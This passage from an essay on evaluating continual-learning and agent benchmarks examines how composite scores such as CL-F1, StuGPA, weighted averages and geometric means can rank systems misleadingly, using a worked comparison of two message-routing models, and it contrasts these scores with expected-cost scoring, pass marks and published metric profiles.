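LwF ranks first with all three sets of weights, but in both accuracy-heavy versions, EWC would rank first if model size were left out. Model size has a weight of only 5%, but LwF scores 1.00 on it and EWC 0.40, which gives LwF a 0.03 advantage on that criterion. Forward transfer does not affect the ranking at any weight because all five strategies score 0.10, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

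A criterion's stated weight is therefore a poor guide to its influence, which also depends on how much the systems differ on it. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026), which grades the robustness of stock-trading strategies, reports that one component with a stated weight of 0.10 still contributed 39.2%.

A model that stops learning after the first task would do well on the 2018 score. Suppose it is right 80% of the time on that task and 10% of the time on the other nine. Its accuracy criterion is only 0.23, but it forgets nothing, never grows and stores no examples. With equal weights and the same computing score as naive training, its composite is 0.54, higher than that of every strategy except LwF. With a full computing score, its composite is 0.62 and it ranks first.

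Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues call their composite optional and consider it most meaningful when a community has agreed on a criterion or the setting makes the weights clear. Weights also need to be published carefully. Their paper prints two versions of the second set, and only one reproduces the published scores.

### SWE-Bench-CL: plasticity and stability

*SWE-Bench-CL*, the benchmark of 273 software bugs in eight sequences, proposes a composite called CL-F1. Plasticity, P, is the average success rate right after each task. Stability, S, is 1 minus the forgetting measure. CL-F1 is their harmonic mean:

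CL-F1 = 2 × P × S / (P + S)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two values, and *SWE-Bench-CL* uses one to penalise an imbalance between learning and retention. For weak agents, however, forgetting barely changes the score. Suppose an agent solves 30% of the bugs when they are new. If it can still solve all of those at the end, S is 1 and CL-F1 is 0.46. If it can no longer solve any of them, forgetting is 0.30, S is 0.70 and CL-F1 is 0.42. CL-F1 falls by only 0.04 because S measures the loss in absolute terms, and this agent can lose at most 0.30. For an agent that solves 80% of new bugs, forgetting all of them lowers CL-F1 from 0.89 to 0.32.

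*SWE-Bench-CL* reports no composite results. Agents generally solved fewer than 8.5% of the bugs in its trial runs, and the paper describes these results as unreliable because the test software did not fit the new sequences. An agent with a success rate of 8.5% would have a CL-F1 of 0.157 if it forgot nothing and 0.156 if it forgot everything. Defining stability (S) as the share of earlier successes that survive would make the score more sensitive to forgetting, because S would be zero if the agent forgot everything.

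CL-F1 can also give a higher score to an agent that never learns than to one that does. An agent that solves 70% of the bugs without any memory has a stability of 1 and a CL-F1 of 0.82. An agent whose memory raises its success rate from 40% to 60%, with five points of forgetting, gets only 0.74.

A more general version, CL-Fβ, lets evaluators give stability more weight by setting the parameter β above 1. With β = 2, the agent that solves 30% of the bugs and forgets nothing scores 0.68 instead of 0.46, so scores computed with different values of β are not comparable.

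*SWE-Bench-CL* also proposes a larger composite, CL-Score. It adds final average accuracy, forward transfer, BWT, the area under the learning curve and CL-Fβ, and subtracts forgetting. Evaluators can choose weights for most of these terms. (The list of weights includes one for efficient use of tools, but the formula leaves that term out.)

This composite counts the same loss several times. Suppose all weights are 1, β is 1, and an agent that solves 70% of new bugs loses an average of ten points on earlier ones. The forgetting term and BWT each lower the composite by 0.10, final accuracy lowers it by nearly 0.10, and CL-F1 lowers it by 0.04. Together they lower it by about 0.33, not counting any effect on the learning curve.

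### StuLife: a grade-point average for agents

Cai, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning*, created StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a term at college. Its 1,284 tasks include going to lectures, choosing courses, booking library seats and taking exams. The composite, StuGPA, has a maximum of 100 points:

StuGPA = exams (50) + class attendance (30) + campus life (20)

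Campus life consists of tasks for an academic adviser (8 points), club activities (6) and personal responsibility (6). Attendance depends on the agent being in the right place at the right time, whether or not it answers correctly in class.

The human baseline scored 85.24. GPT-5 had the highest StuGPA of the language models, but Grok 4 did better on most of the underlying measures. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

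| | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| StuGPA | 17.90 | 17.38 |
| Overall success rate | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| Exam tasks solved, out of 160 | 27 | 30 |
| Other tasks solved that need long-term memory, out of 394 | 9 | 29 |

Long-term retention, which a benchmark for lifelong learning might be expected to reward, affects StuGPA mainly through the exams, and Grok 4's advantage in retention lies mostly outside them. GPT-5 makes up the difference with attendance and campus life, so its lead depends on the 50-point weight for exams. If exams counted for more than about 61 points and the other parts shrank in proportion, Grok 4 would lead.

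These results also come from runs in which agents carried no history from one task to the next. An agent could retain information only by saving it with a tool, such as the calendar, and looking it up later. Cai and colleagues therefore warn that the retention rate does not measure a model's own memory.

In a separate test, Qwen3-235B ran with different instructions and memory systems. Its StuGPA ranged from 10.98 with a simple retrieval system to 21.07 with a combination of planning advice, step-by-step skills and memory. The composite can also rise while an important ability declines. Instructions for specific skills raised StuGPA from 16.03 to 17.28, but the success rate on tasks the agent had to start by itself fell from 1.8% to 0.9%.

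The responsibility score is also a problem, because agents start with all six points and lose some for infractions, such as booking a library seat and not using it. Under the printed rule, an agent that does nothing all term keeps all six, which is more than the 5.81 that Llama 3.1 8B earned in total. Exams alone should account for about 5.3 of Llama's points, leaving only about 0.5 for everything else, so either it committed many infractions or the scoring program applies a stricter rule.

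### An example with all four measures

No published benchmark appears to combine retention, AURC, drift alarms and escalation in one score. *Continual-ARC* (2026) lists what related benchmarks measure. For example, Continual World reports performance, forgetting and transfer, and StuLife reports retention and its own grade.

Saeed and colleagues come closest, with separate results for abstention, drift alarms and learning without forgetting. With their certified thresholds, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. One of their detectors caught 95% to 99% of shifts in how often each option was correct. Their smallest model was 70.5% accurate after a series of updates. It is not obvious how much improvement in one of these results would make up for a decline in another.

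A composite of all four measures therefore has to be an invented example. Suppose the company compares two routers:

| Measure | How the company scales it | Router A | Router B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 1 − forgetting measure | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Selective prediction | 1 − normalised AURC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Drift alarms | Average days between false alarms / 100, at most 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Escalation | Share of the router's errors that go to a reviewer | 0.85 | 0.60 |

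The choice of router depends on how the company combines these scores:

| Method | Router A | Router B | Better router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.750 | 0.738 | A |
| Double weight for drift alarms | 0.680 | 0.740 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.713 | 0.733 | B |
| Equal weights, full marks at 80 days | 0.775 | 0.784 | B |
| Equal weights, full marks at 60 days | 0.817 | 0.800 | A |

Doubling the weight on drift alarms is more than enough to put B ahead of A. If the other three weights stay equal, raising the drift-alarm share of the total weight from 25% to just over about 28% is sufficient.

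The last two rows change only the scale. Lowering the limit from 100 days to 80 widens the gap between the routers on drift alarms, which puts B ahead. At 60 days, B has already reached the maximum, so A catches up.

The geometric mean is less sensitive to such choices. Changing the limit from 100 days to 80 multiplies both drift scores by 1.25, so the ratio between the routers' composites stays the same. *FIT to Forget* (2026), on removing selected knowledge from language models, uses geometric means for this scale invariance and to keep any single factor from dominating. But a factor close to zero still dominates, because it pulls the whole mean toward zero.

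### Useless systems with good scores

A quick way to test a composite is to calculate it for systems that nobody would want. Here the company spoils router B in several ways while leaving its other scores unchanged:

| System | Retention | Selective prediction | Drift alarms | Escalation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.738 |
| B, never updated | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.788 |
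| B, escalating every message | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.838 |
| B, with a detector that never fires | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.800 |
| All three faults and random confidence | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.750 |

Each of the three faults raises B's score above router A's 0.750. The system in the last row ties with A even though its model never learns, its detector never signals and employees read every message.

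The never-updated router does well because the composite doesn't measure accuracy on new material. Its other scores would probably fall as the messages changed, but they could fall by 0.15 in total before it dropped to A's level. Without a cap, retention can even exceed full marks for a model that has learned almost nothing. On MVTec-LOCO, a second collection of defect images that Weatherly and Lin used, the near-random detector DNE had a forgetting score of −0.022, so its uncapped retention would be 1.022. Adding accuracy on the newest data to the composite removes the advantage of never learning.

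Escalating every message leaves AURC unchanged, but the company can expose this fault by replacing the escalation score with cost per case.

The silent detector gets a perfect score because the company counted only false alarms. If it scored zero instead, as such a detector does in Iovine and colleagues' composite, router B's average would fall to 0.55 and its geometric mean to 0.

Some versions of the geometric mean avoid this zero. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds a small offset ε to each score and divides by 1 + ε. Router B with a drift score of zero then scores 0.14 with ε = 0.001, 0.25 with ε = 0.01 and 0.44 with ε = 0.1. The paper notes that the result depends on the offset and that the formula still sets no absolute safety requirement.

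### Counting the same fault twice

In the example, selective prediction and escalation both depend on how well the router's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an update makes that confidence random while 20% of messages still go to reviewers. The selective prediction score falls from 0.80 to 0. Reviewers receive about 20% of the errors instead of, say, 74%, so the escalation score falls by 0.54. This one fault lowers the average by 0.34, while a complete failure of the drift detector could lower it by at most 0.25.

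The company can reduce the overlap by averaging the two scores first and giving that average a single weight. Retention, drift alarms and confidence then count for a third each, and router B leads by 0.750 to 0.725. The company could instead measure escalation by factors that AURC leaves out, such as the reviewers' error rate and the length of their queue.

A composite with equal weights still favors some qualities over others when its measures overlap. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) ranks image classifiers by averaging eight scaled measures with equal weights, to avoid subjective preferences. Two of the eight are kinds of calibration error, which together have a quarter of the weight. The Brier score and log loss also depend partly on calibration, and AURC depends partly on accuracy, another of the eight. The choice of measures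 therefore determined much of the weighting.

### When one score is useful

A purchasing team that can sign only one contract still has to choose a system, and a program that tries 500 training settings overnight needs a rule for choosing which one to keep. A team without a formula will weigh the measures anyway, perhaps differently for each supplier. Publishing the formula before seeing the bids at least prevents the team from adjusting the weights to suit a favourite.

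Weights also matter less than these examples suggest when one system is best on every part. Any weighted average will then put it first.

A score on a fixed test is safest when people use it once. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* describes how a user can submit one variant and use its score to choose the next. After many rounds, the score partly reflects luck on the test data, and the scoring service never receives the variants that the user rejected. The paper's proposed remedies include limiting the number of submissions and keeping a final test period locked during development.

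People can also easily read too much into a single number. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that people who use a score to deploy a model or certify it as safe treat it as evidence of a general property, such as reliability, and not just as a result on particular test items. An average of 0.75 can come from a good router with frequent false alarms or from the useless system in the last row of the table.

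### Costs, pass marks and profiles

Expected cost is also a single number, but its weights are prices. Suppose both routers would misroute 940 of 10,000 messages a month if they decided every one. Router A escalates 3,000 messages and router B 1,500, and the reviewers make no mistakes. A misrouted message costs 10 units, a review costs 1 and a false drift alarm costs 1,000:

| Monthly cost | Router A | Router B |
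|---|---|---|
| Errors that no reviewer sees | 141 × 10 = 1,410 | 376 × 10 = 3,760 |
| Reviews | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| False alarms | 0.75 × 1,000 = 750 | 0.40 × 1,000 = 400 |
| **Total** | **5,160** | **5,660** |

Router A is cheaper unless a false alarm costs more than about 2,400 reviews. The company can check that figure against its records, but it has no records of how much drift alarms matter compared with retention.

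Using cost as the score also avoids most double counting. The company doesn't need to price forgetting and missed drifts separately, because they show up as misrouted messages. But if the model forgets something customers don't need that month, such as how to handle returns in June, the cost won't reflect it, so the company still has to re-test old abilities separately.

*A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to alarms. A correct alarm adds the F1 improvement that retraining would bring, and a missed drift subtracts the same amount. A correct silence adds a constant set by the user, and a false alarm adds whatever retraining would gain minus that constant. If the constant is 0.05 and retraining after a drift would gain 0.20, four correct silences offset one missed drift. A detector that never fires can therefore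 have a positive total when drift is rare, so this score also needs a silent detector as a baseline.

Unlike a weighted average, pass marks do not let a system make up for a failure with high scores on other measures. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* uses them to decide how much autonomy a system gets. A system that misses a critical mark, or whose confidence intervals are too wide, is suitable only for research. Systems that do better can work with a person who checks the important fields, or can accept certain low-risk documents on their own.

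The test that Saeed and colleagues apply to each update, with its five-point limit on lost accuracy, is also a pass mark. On the smallest model, their full method beat every continual-learning method they compared it with, but on a larger model it was 0.4 to 1.4 points less accurate than the other methods. Saeed and colleagues attribute this gap to their conservative test for updates.

*Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) reports how much learning a retention limit prevents. It tests the limit on a classifier that recognises activities such as walking from smartphone sensor data. The classifier learns from five groups of people in turn. After each group, the method stores up to 256 examples that it never uses for training and checks later updates against them.

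A pass mark for each update does not limit the total loss. If each update may lower accuracy on old tasks by five points, five updates can lower it by 25, unless the company compares each new version with the best earlier one. Small samples also cause errors. Suppose an update changes one answer in ten, and each change is equally likely to be from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On 50 stored examples, accuracy would appear to drop by more than five points about one time in eight, even though the update causes no loss on average.

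When evaluators don't know the costs and no mark is obviously right, they can publish all the measures as a profile. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* does this for 15 agents, showing accuracy and an overall reliability score next to separate results for consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. A reader who cares mostly about safety can therefore ignore the overall score.

A profile can include a composite if it also shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends basing the weights on the intended use, publishing them before the evaluation and then testing plausible alternatives. For the two routers, A leads in 59% of cases and B in 41% if every possible set of weights is equally likely. This is much more useful to a buyer than comparing 0.750 with 0.738, and a buyer mainly concerned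 about false alarms can see that B is the better choice.
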